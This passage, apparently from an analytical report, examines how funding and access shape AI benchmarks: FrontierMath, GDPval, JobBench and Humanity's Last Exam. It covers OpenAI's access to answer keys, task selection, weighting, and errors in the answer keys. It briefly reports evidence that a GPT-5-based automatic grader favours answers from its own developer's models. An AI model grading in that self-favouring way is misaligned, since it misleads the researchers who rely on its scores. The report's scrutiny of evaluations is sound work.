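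Epoch's test could neither confirm nor refute the December figure, because it used a different model, different settings and different problems. If anything, the gap between the two scores is slight evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI trained on the test, because recalling a memorised answer takes little computing and OpenAI's high scores seem to have needed a lot. But the public saw a chart showing 25 per cent and then received a model that scored 10 per cent. OpenAI could have produced the same gap on a benchmark it had no part in, by choosing which result to advertise.

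### Scores on the problems OpenAI cannot see

A better test for an unfair advantage is to compare a model's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its score on the held-out ones. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems it has solutions for.

Tier 4 suits this comparison best. It originally had 50 problems, two of them public. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the remaining 48, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. For Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI has all 290 private statements and 237 of the solutions, which leaves 53 solutions held out. Epoch has published the comparison for successive OpenAI models, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

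| Model | Tier | Solved, of those whose solutions OpenAI has | Solved, of those held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have, which is the opposite of what training on the solutions would produce. The most likely explanation is that the held-out problems happen to be easier. The three results are also less independent than they look, because the models attempted the same 48 problems and GPT-5.2 Pro mostly solved problems that some model had solved before.

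The gap for Tiers 1 to 3 is ten points in the opposite direction. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 15 points in either direction, so the data are consistent with no advantage or a fairly large one. Testing a rival's model on the same two groups of problems would help explain the gap. If Claude or Gemini showed the same gap, the cause would be a difference between the two groups of problems. That explanation would be less likely if only OpenAI's models showed it.

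Epoch has sometimes taken precautions against developers logging the problems during a test. It ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, another company's hosting service, for data security. The service produced so many errors that Epoch scored only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3, which made DeepSeek's result less precise than its competitors'. OpenAI already has the problem statements for those tiers, so such a precaution would be pointless when testing its models.

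### The errors in the problems

In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. The final count was 147 of the original 350, or 42 per cent. The second version, released on 12 June, corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4. It dropped five others from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4, leaving 338.

This is a high error rate for a benchmark that Epoch had presented as the work of experts, and it is about as bad as the rates OpenAI reported for its coding tests. Few people are qualified to review problems this hard, and secrecy reduces the number further. Only Epoch and OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's solutions, so other users could not check and correct them as they could with a public benchmark.

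An earlier correction shows how access to solutions might help a sponsor. In January 2026 Epoch corrected the grading of one Tier 4 problem and the statement of another. Every model that gained a point came from OpenAI. This may be only because OpenAI's models were the strongest on Tier 4 at the time, and Epoch writes that it identified the errors. But only a company with the answer key can see where its own model was wrongly marked down and complain.

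Wrong answer keys could also reveal cheating. A model that gave the same wrong answer as a faulty key, without reasoning that led to it, would probably have seen the key. Epoch now has well over a hundred corrected problems, and someone could check old results on them for such matches.

The full correction did not favour the sponsor, OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the models while the rankings stayed similar, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75 per cent on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That tier has 41 private problems left, so the 13-point gap is about five problems. OpenAI, which paid for the problems, seems to have paid for the correction as well. Epoch AI's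 *Funders* lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its work for OpenAI in 2026, though that may have been a different review.

OpenAI has since retaken the lead. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4, or all but one of the 41 problems. With the best model missing only one problem, Tier 4 can no longer tell the leading models apart, less than two years after the o3 launch.

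### Epoch's promises and its later benchmarks

In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public. In June, Sevilla wrote that OpenAI's position as the only AI company with access had "diminished confidence" in its FrontierMath results. He also committed Epoch to keeping ownership of future benchmarks, offering AI companies equitable access, and naming the funders whenever it released a benchmark. These promises cover only Epoch's own conduct, whereas AEF-1 is a proposed standard for independent evaluators in general.

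The promises did not change existing deals. OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4, the hardest problems, under a deal that included the exclusive access Sevilla was criticising. OpenAI presumably owns these problems on the same terms as the first 300.

Epoch's next mathematics benchmark followed the new rules. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which started with 14 problems in January 2026, consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there is no answer key to leak. For each problem, Epoch has a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions, and it sells access to these verifiers. *Epoch AI's FrontierMath*, the launch post, names Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, as the pilot's funder and promises access on uniform terms, with no exclusive deals.

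By July 2026, however, only OpenAI had bought access, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Any other company can now get the same access by paying the fee, which was not possible with the original problems. Until one does, OpenAI is again the only developer that can check its models' attempts whenever it likes. If the verifier accepts a solution, the buyer has to tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

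FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, consists of 68 unsolved problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems and the code for running the test are public, so nobody has to buy them. A model must write its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems within a budget of $300 per problem, while four other models, two of them Anthropic's, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra many more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. Astra's attempts used over $220,000 of computing in total, including roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch was right to leave the extra solutions out of the official score, because it reports no such extra attempts for the other models.

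Epoch now takes money from several of the companies it tests. Its list of paid work includes evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. xAI paid for a test of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published the result, a score of 2 per cent on Tier 4. Having several clients makes Epoch less dependent on any one of them, but it still depends partly on the industry, although most of its money comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The list gives amounts for most donations but none for paid work, so readers cannot tell how much OpenAI paid for FrontierMath.

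### Whether OpenAI's money changed the mathematics

Friedman's pilot came before OpenAI's involvement, so OpenAI did not give Epoch the idea of testing advanced mathematics. Sevilla said the subject was chosen because hard problems would show how well AI can reason about something new. OpenAI's influence is easier to see in the benchmark's size and difficulty. Epoch has said work on this scale needs substantial resources, and OpenAI later paid for an even harder set. OpenAI also contributed technical expertise, which could have affected the choice of problems, though there is no evidence that it steered Epoch towards any branch of mathematics.

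The need for automatic grading had a clearer effect. Every FrontierMath problem must have an answer that a program can compare with a key, so the benchmark cannot include problems whose answer is a proof or a new theory. Epoch's later Open Problems has a similar restriction, even though Epoch owns it and a philanthropic grant paid for its pilot. Epoch acknowledges that Open Problems leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where solutions are easiest to check, and that many important questions cannot be included. FrontierMath would therefore probably have covered much the same mathematics under a different funder. The Erdős benchmark does accept proofs, but its problems reflect one man's interests, and a model can fail because it cannot translate a good argument into Lean.

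Coverage bias is more plausible in the choice to fund mathematics problems at all. Few businesses need research-level number theory, so OpenAI was probably not advertising that skill to customers, but a developer gains from having more tests in a subject where its models are relatively strong. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a May 2026 finding that Anthropic's Claude models did worse on mathematics than their general level would predict, and better on software engineering. In September, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's combined mathematics score while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on software. An average of many benchmarks will therefore tend to rank OpenAI higher if more of them test mathematics. OpenAI could not have counted on this when it commissioned the problems in 2024, and Claude Fable 5's lead in June 2026 shows how quickly such an advantage can disappear.

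## GDPval: an AI company's sample of professional work

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark based on work that employers pay for. It is named after gross domestic product (GDP) and has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals wrote each task around the kind of document they produce at work, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. OpenAI chose the occupations, paid the professionals and the graders, and included its own models in the evaluation. It also published its selection rule in enough detail for outsiders to see its effects.

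### From GDP to 44 occupations

To choose the occupations, OpenAI first selected every sector that contributed more than 5 per cent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024 (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Nine sectors qualified, from real estate (13.8 per cent) to information, which includes media and publishing (5.4 per cent). Together they produce about three-quarters of GDP.

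OpenAI then filtered for computer work. It had its model GPT-4o label each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, as digital or not. It kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of the total by weight. The weights came from O*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is. OpenAI divided each rating by its maximum and averaged the three, and a task's weight was its average as a share of the occupation's total.

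Within each sector, OpenAI took the five qualifying occupations with the largest wage bills (number of workers multiplied by average pay). Retail has only four, presumably because no fifth passed the filter, so the total is 44. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Each occupation has 30 tasks, and OpenAI has released five of them, which makes 220 public tasks in all.

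This procedure left OpenAI little room to pick occupations that suited its models, because the GDP and wage figures come from government statistics. It had more discretion over the cut-offs and the labels. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls the 60 per cent threshold a starting point, chosen to focus on occupations where AI could most affect productivity. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues say they stopped at nine sectors and five occupations in each because of their budget. They also compared GPT-4o's labels with a classification of jobs by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. As expected, occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on non-routine mental work and lower on manual work. Some classifications are still odd, such as counting concierges and recreation workers as mainly digital.

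### The professionals who wrote the tasks

OpenAI required its experts to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and they had 14 on average. It advertised on platforms such as LinkedIn, approached people directly and accepted about one applicant in ten. Applicants went through an AI-assisted interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Most of those accepted lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the lowest pay was $40 an hour. In the first version of the paper, OpenAI also thanks unnamed "vendor partners", probably companies that recruit experts for AI developers.

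The experts based the tasks on their work experience and matched them to O*NET's list for their occupation, so that the tasks would cover the job broadly. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the expert's finished work, which serves as the standard of comparison. A conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) shows a concierge task in which the model has to turn a list of steps and a set of screenshots into a formatted PDF manual for booking members' lodgings at a private golf club in Hawaii. The experts estimated that half the tasks would take a professional four hours or less and that the longest would take 605 hours. Contributors had to leave out confidential material or replace it with fictional data, so the tasks are reconstructions of real work.

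OpenAI's models screened each draft task and flagged any that seemed irrelevant to the occupation, too simple, or not mainly computer work. Unlike the filtering for ANLI, this screening did not test whether a model could do the task, and the experts could ignore the flags. At least three people, and five on average, then reviewed each draft. They included someone from the same occupation, who checked that a colleague could do the task with the information provided. The professionals supplied the content, while OpenAI decided which occupations to cover and what counted as an acceptable task.

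### Grading against an expert

A grader from the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranks them. The headline score is usually the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's work as good as or better than the human expert's. For the first results, OpenAI collected three answers to each public task from each model and gave every answer to three graders, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The average comparison took more than an hour. At $40 an hour, grading a single model would cost about $80,000 or more if graders made each comparison separately, which few outsiders could afford.

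Two graders who assessed the same answer agreed 71 per cent of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one saw a tie and the other a winner. Graders picking a winner at random would agree 50 per cent of the time, so this result is closer to chance than to full agreement. OpenAI also had other experts reassess GPT-5 answers that had lost to the human's. They preferred GPT-5's answer in 23 per cent of their ratings.

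Random disagreement mostly averages out over 1,980 comparisons and favours no company. But it weakens the claim that a model "matches an expert", because on many tasks a second expert would have picked the other answer. OpenAI accepted noisier grades than SWE-bench's unit tests give to cover work that no program can check.

### What the sample leaves out

The 44 occupations are about 6 per cent of the 761 that remained after OpenAI dropped catch-all categories. The wage bill a digital occupation needed for inclusion depended on its sector. The fifth and last place in professional services went to project management specialists, with a wage bill of $108.77 billion, while in real estate it went to concierges, with $1.80 billion.

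GDPval excludes physical work at two stages. The 60 per cent filter removes occupations that consist mostly of physical work, and the 44 occupations include no cooks, drivers or builders. Registered nurses passed the filter, but the review then required every task to be mainly computer work, so a nurse's task can be writing a care plan but not treating a patient.

Much office work is missing too. Patwardhan and colleagues say they excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that the paper counts, or 14 per cent, and 26 of O*NET's 41 broader "work activities". The public set has five tasks per occupation, which is too few to cover a whole job. The full set has 30 per occupation and presumably covers more.

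The instructions are also unusually clear. Graders judged 89 per cent of the tasks well specified. In practice, a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is needed at all. OpenAI tested how much this matters by cutting the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

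These gaps are a coverage bias with no outcome bias, because they make AI in general look more capable of professional work than it is without favouring OpenAI over its competitors. OpenAI acknowledges most of them, but a reader who sees only the name GDPval and a percentage would not know about them.

### Equal weights for unequal occupations

OpenAI used wages to decide which occupations to include, but not how much each one counts. General and operations managers earn $477.16 billion a year in total, 265 times as much as concierges, and each occupation supplies 30 tasks. The effect is clearer by sector:

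| Sector, as GDPval groups occupations | Share of tasks | Share of the 44 occupations' wages |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 11% | 25% |
| Health care | 11% | 20% |
| Retail | 9% | 19% |
| Finance | 11% | 14% |
| Wholesale | 11% | 9% |
| Manufacturing | 11% | 7% |
| Government | 11% | 4% |
| Real estate | 11% | 2% |
| Information | 11% | 1% |

Real estate has the largest share of GDP but one of the smallest shares of wages, because most of its output is rent rather than labour. The retail figure is also misleading, because OpenAI assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members. General and operations managers therefore count as retail, though they work in every kind of business.

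If a model matched the experts on 80 per cent of the concierge tasks and 40 per cent of the managers' tasks, its average for the two occupations would be 60 per cent with equal weights, but barely above 40 per cent with weights based on wages. A GDPval score of 60 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 60 per cent of $3 trillion worth of work.

Equal weights have the practical advantage of limiting how much any one task can affect the score. The published results rest on five tasks per occupation. With wage weights, the five tasks for managers would make up 16 per cent of the score, so one unusual task could move the total by three points.

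The weights also show that GDPval is not just another coding benchmark. Software developers earn 8 per cent of the 44 occupations' wages but account for only 2 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI could have justified weighting the tasks by wages, which would have given the most weight to software development, where AI tools already sold well.

### Whether the first results favoured OpenAI

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with graders rating 47.6 per cent of its answers at least as good as the expert's. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 38.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 34.1 per cent for its o3. (TechRadar describes these figures as how often the AI did better than the expert, but the 47.6 per cent includes ties.) As with SWE-Lancer, OpenAI published a ranking with Anthropic at the top. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI deliberately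 favoured its own models, though it does not show that the comparison was fair to everyone.

The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content of the answers. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who recognised a model might have scored its answers higher or lower as a result.

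The models also worked under different conditions. OpenAI ran its own models with web search, a tool for running code and preinstalled software. It ran Claude, Google's Gemini and Grok through their makers' apps, because file handling was less reliable through the APIs. OpenAI did this to get the best performance from the competitors, and it seems to have worked for Claude, whose app had a new feature for creating files. Claude led on every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 was ahead.

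Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested file or delivered the wrong format in about 12 per cent of its answers and Grok 4 in about 11 per cent, compared with roughly 2 per cent for Claude and GPT-5. The apps, rather than the models, may have caused some of those failures. OpenAI's setup could therefore have unintentionally put Gemini and Grok at a disadvantage and affected the lower half of the ranking.

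The free automatic grader that OpenAI offers to other researchers poses a clearer risk. It is based on GPT-5 and agreed with human graders 66 per cent of the time, nearly as often as human graders agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models favour their own answers. They recommend using human graders, although they cost far more.

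OpenAI's announcement favoured AI models in general more than OpenAI's own. It reported that models completed the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, while noting that this counts only the model's running time and fees. The paper has a more useful calculation, which includes the time an expert spends checking and redoing the work. An expert needs 404 minutes for the average public task and GPT-5 needs about 4.5, which makes it about 90 times as fast, but checking its answer takes an expert another 109 minutes. In the 61 per cent of cases where the answer is not good enough, the expert then does the whole task, which adds an average of 246 minutes across all tasks. The total is about 360 minutes, so an expert using GPT-5 is 1.12 times as fast as one working alone.

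### What OpenAI could learn from its own benchmark

OpenAI has all 1,320 tasks, the experts' finished work and the graders' written reasons for their choices, while its competitors have only the requests and reference files for 220 tasks. OpenAI has described two ways it used this advantage.

Graders' comments showed that GPT-5 lost comparisons mostly because of formatting, and black squares had appeared in more than half of the PDFs it made. OpenAI wrote a long prompt instructing the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see if its performance on GDPval would improve, and it did.

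Neither step is cheating, and customers benefit from documents without black squares. But the later scores of OpenAI's models are harder to interpret, because they may partly reflect practice on this style of task. Any developer can practise on the public tasks, but only OpenAI can practise on the other 1,100, so those could serve as a holdout set only for testing competitors' models.

### Scores since the launch

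At its launch in December 2025, GPT-5.2 met or exceeded the experts' standard 70.9 per cent of the time (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5.4 later reached 83.0 per cent. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists an official OpenAI launch score of 84.9 per cent, recorded on 23 April 2026. The public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, as Epoch AI notes, so readers comparing scores need to check which measure each one uses.

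OpenAI has said that future versions will cover more occupations and include interactive work and vaguer instructions, but it does not appear to have released one. It also invited its customers to contribute to a future round. Customers' tasks could be more realistic than those an outside expert reconstructs from memory, but they would move the sample towards companies that already buy from OpenAI, a shift the present rule avoids.

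The most active successor is Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which runs newer models on the 220 public tasks. It gives every model the same harness, with a command line and web access. It compares the models' answers with each other and turns the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so the three are effectively tied. No OpenAI model is in the top 15, so OpenAI's latest models either scored below 1730 or were not tested.

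Using the same harness for every model removes one doubt about OpenAI's comparison. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies a single run per task and a panel of judges instead of OpenAI's professional graders. The ratings compare models only with one another, so they don't measure whether any model matches a human expert, which was GDPval's original purpose. Artificial Analysis now reports the benchmark separately from its main index.

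### JobBench: tasks that workers want to hand over

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), from the University of Washington and other institutions, object to selecting tasks by economic value. They argue that this treats AI as a replacement for workers, and they would rather measure whether AI can do the tasks workers want to be rid of.

Li and colleagues built JobBench from Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over the duties O*NET lists for their occupations. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, then ranked those by total wages. Within the 35 occupations they chose, they kept duties that also scored above 3, that a computer could handle and that they could grade.

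The resulting list is quite different from OpenAI's. About 13 of JobBench's 35 occupations also appear in GDPval, including lawyers, reporters and mechanical engineers. JobBench adds bookkeepers, court clerks and data entry keyers. It leaves out general and operations managers, registered nurses and software developers, which have the three largest wage bills in GDPval and together make up over a third of its total.

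Li and colleagues also criticise GDPval because its tasks supply neatly packaged material and require a polished document. In their example, a GDPval task for reporters involves editing a story from sources that someone has already assembled. The reporters in the survey most wanted help with checking facts against reference materials, so the JobBench task requires the model to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance and find the communities at risk. Li and colleagues illustrate the contrast with only two occupations, which is too few to characterise 1,320 tasks, but OpenAI's own experiment with shorter instructions supports their point.

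JobBench has 130 tasks, half in a main set and half in an easier one. Experts from Upwork and the research platform Prolific helped write and refine them, with assistance from AI tools. The tasks average 35.6 yes-or-no criteria each, grouped into chains, and an answer earns a chain's points only if it meets every criterion in it. An AI model marks the answers. On the main set, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9 per cent, GPT-5.5 42.7 and GPT-5.4 38.9, each in its developer's own harness. No model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19 per cent.

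GPT-5.4 scored 38.9 per cent on JobBench and 83.0 per cent on GDPval, and Li and colleagues use this contrast to argue that GDPval is close to its ceiling. JobBench is probably harder, since GPT-5.4 took 2.4 times as long on its main tasks. But the GDPval score is the share of comparisons in which the model at least equalled a person, while the JobBench score is the share of points it earned on a strict marking scheme. Without scores from human professionals on JobBench, nobody can tell how far 38.9 per cent is from an expert's level.

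JobBench's task filter also limits what it can find. Li and colleagues ran several AI agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents between them passed more than 90 per cent of the marking scheme. This removes faulty criteria, but it also removes work that no current AI can do, however much workers would like to hand it over.

JobBench was funded by IBM and US government bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. None of these funders makes a model on the leaderboard, yet JobBench excludes physical work and live collaboration, as GDPval does. The shared exclusions may therefore reflect the practical limits of testing rather than OpenAI's commercial interests, since it is easy to send a model a folder of files and grade what comes back, whoever funds the benchmark. But Li and colleagues designed JobBench in response to GDPval, so they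 may have inherited some of its limits.

### What each rule assumes about value

Selecting occupations by wages assumes that the importance of automating an occupation depends on how much employers spend on it. That is sensible for a company looking for savings or an economist estimating which payrolls AI could affect, and it suits OpenAI, which sells its models to employers. But a wage bill doesn't measure how much good the work does. Unpaid care has no wage bill, and an occupation moves up the ranking when its members get a pay rise, even if their work stays the same.

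JobBench's rule assumes that workers are the best judges of what AI should do for them. Workers know better than statisticians which duties are tedious, but those who fear for their jobs may give low ratings to duties that AI could do well. The survey also leaves out the people who use the work. Reporters may be glad to hand over fact-checking, for example, while their readers might prefer that a person did it. Li and colleagues expect that automating unwanted duties will make workers more satisfied and more productive, but a JobBench score doesn't measure satisfaction or productivity.

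## Humanity's Last Exam and APEX: benchmarks from companies that sell training data

OpenAI probably built GDPval with help from data vendors, which recruit experts such as doctors, lawyers and mathematicians and sell their work to AI developers. An expert might write an answer for a model to imitate, rank several answers, or write a training task with a marking guide. Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI, three of the best-known vendors, also publish benchmarks that rank models, including their customers' models.

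A vendor that both sells training data and builds benchmarks has two interests. It may want a good customer's model to do well, which would produce outcome bias. It also gains when a benchmark shows that models in general lack some expert skill, because the obvious remedy is more training data from experts in that field. This second interest doesn't favour any particular developer, and a vendor can act on it honestly by testing whatever models do badly.

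### An open call with prizes

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is a set of 2,500 academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and Scale AI. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had the idea after a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests were too easy. The organisers describe their method in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature under the names of the two organisations and a consortium of contributors.

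In late 2024, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI invited experts anywhere to submit questions for Humanity's Last Exam. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, $500,000 in total, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Questions had to be original, hard to look up, and answerable in a few words or by multiple choice. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

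The exam had so many suppliers that no single one could influence it much, although the contributors include employees of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The organisers had far more influence because they set the rules, paid for the reviewing and picked the winners. *Humanity's Last Exam* declares no competing interests, but Bansal and Maini (2025) show in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Scale AI's website listed two model developers, OpenAI and Cohere, as customers. OpenAI's models appear in the main results table of *Humanity's Last Exam*.

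### What the filter kept

Before a contributor could submit a question, the platform tested it on four leading models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions without an image also went to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The platform logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. About 6,000 remained after rounds of human review, and the organisers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set from these.

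Scale AI announced that models could answer fewer than 10 per cent of the questions. Much higher scores were unlikely, because the organisers had thrown out most of the questions that models got right. The Nature paper acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design. An exam that every model fails is good advertising for a company that sells expert knowledge to AI developers. But academics also want new benchmarks to be hard, and SWE-bench, which had no vendor behind it, started with a top score of 2 per cent.

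The filter also put particular developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0 per cent on the whole exam, which consisted largely of questions it had already answered incorrectly. DeepSeek's R1, which the organisers had not used as a filter, scored 8.5 per cent on the text-only questions. Four of the six filtering models came from OpenAI, so the filter most disadvantaged one of Scale AI's own customers. This counts against the suspicion that Scale built the exam to flatter its clients. The effect has faded because none of today's leading models were used in the filtering.

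The effect on coverage is harder to determine. Mathematics makes up 41 per cent of the exam, against 11 per cent for biology and medicine, 9 per cent for the humanities and social sciences, and 4 per cent for engineering. The organisers say they emphasised mathematics to test deep reasoning, but their method would have favoured it anyway. Mathematicians can invent new problems that have a single number as the answer. The rules banned open-ended questions and matters of interpretation, so a historian who needs a question with a short, undisputed answer that models can't give will often end up asking about an obscure fact. The filter also removed a field's core material if models could already answer questions about it, however important that material is to people who work in the field. Comparing the subjects of all 70,000 attempts with those of the final 2,500 questions would show how much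 of the mix came from the filter and how much from who submitted questions.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so the question usually passes the filter. If 3 per cent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, 2,100 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 16 per cent, would be faulty before human review.

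Contributors couldn't tell from the filter whether their question was hard or wrong, and they could win money either way. Review was not a reliable safeguard, because the questions were so specialised that the organisers expected reviewers only to check that each one followed the guidelines, not to verify its solution in full. Some questions also draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily check against published work.

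### Disputes over the answer key

Several groups have since looked for errors, with very different results:

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers, before release | Samples of 200 questions | Experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of answers |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| The organisers, in reply | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18%, or 25% if one objection is enough |
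| Alibaba | All 2,500 questions | 668 sound as published, 1,143 repaired, 689 uncertain |

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, used human experts and AI to compare the official answers with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set. In one question it disputed, the official answer for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms.

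The organisers replied that one dissenting expert is not enough to condemn a question. In several cases, only one reviewer knew the decades-old paper or basic concept that settled the answer. The organisers had several experts review each question in a similar subset, let the question's author reply, and found disagreement on about 18 per cent. The figure rose to 25 per cent when they counted every question to which any one expert objected, so the choice of rule accounts for most of the gap between them and FutureHouse. Each side had a reason to prefer its own rule, but even under the organisers' rule, roughly one answer in six is in dispute.

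The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from Alibaba, which competes on the exam with its Qwen models. It combined review by outside experts, repeated attempts by leading models, and a final decision by Alibaba's own reviewers. Only 668 questions passed without changes. The rest, nearly three-quarters of the exam, were repaired or classed as uncertain, but their answers were not necessarily wrong. A repair could consist of adding a missing condition or fixing a formula, and the uncertain questions may be sound.

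The eight models they tested scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Gains this large suggest that the old key marked many correct answers as wrong. Part of the gain could be an artefact, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when checking and repairing questions. Experts made the final decisions, but this use of models' answers may still have biased some of the new answers towards those that models tend to give. Alibaba has a conflict of interest in correcting an exam used to test its own models, but it released the corrected questions with a record of the changes, so its competitors can check them.

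The repairs also narrowed the exam. Alibaba's experts corrected questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could establish the right answer. They put flawed questions from fields more open to interpretation in the uncertain group. The set of verified and repaired questions therefore has fewer errors but covers even less of the humanities. OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench similarly made the test fairer but left fewer long tasks.

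The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued their own refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge. It gives the set a 10 per cent weight in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of nine evaluations. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on HLE-Diamond, according to the firm's announcement of version 5 of the index.

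A cleaner set became necessary because scores on the original had risen so fast. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) thought, in the first version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, that models could pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5 per cent on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page, and Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent with tools for Claude Fable 5.2 in its launch post in November 2026. If 15 per cent of the answers in the benchmark's key are wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 85 per cent. As the leading models approach that ceiling, their ranking depends more on the errors in the key.

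### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI development at Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale ranks AI models, and its largest shareholder was now one of the companies competing in those rankings. Google and OpenAI, both large customers, reportedly began withdrawing their business, partly out of concern that Meta could learn about their research. If so, Scale became more dependent on Meta when it most needed to look neutral.

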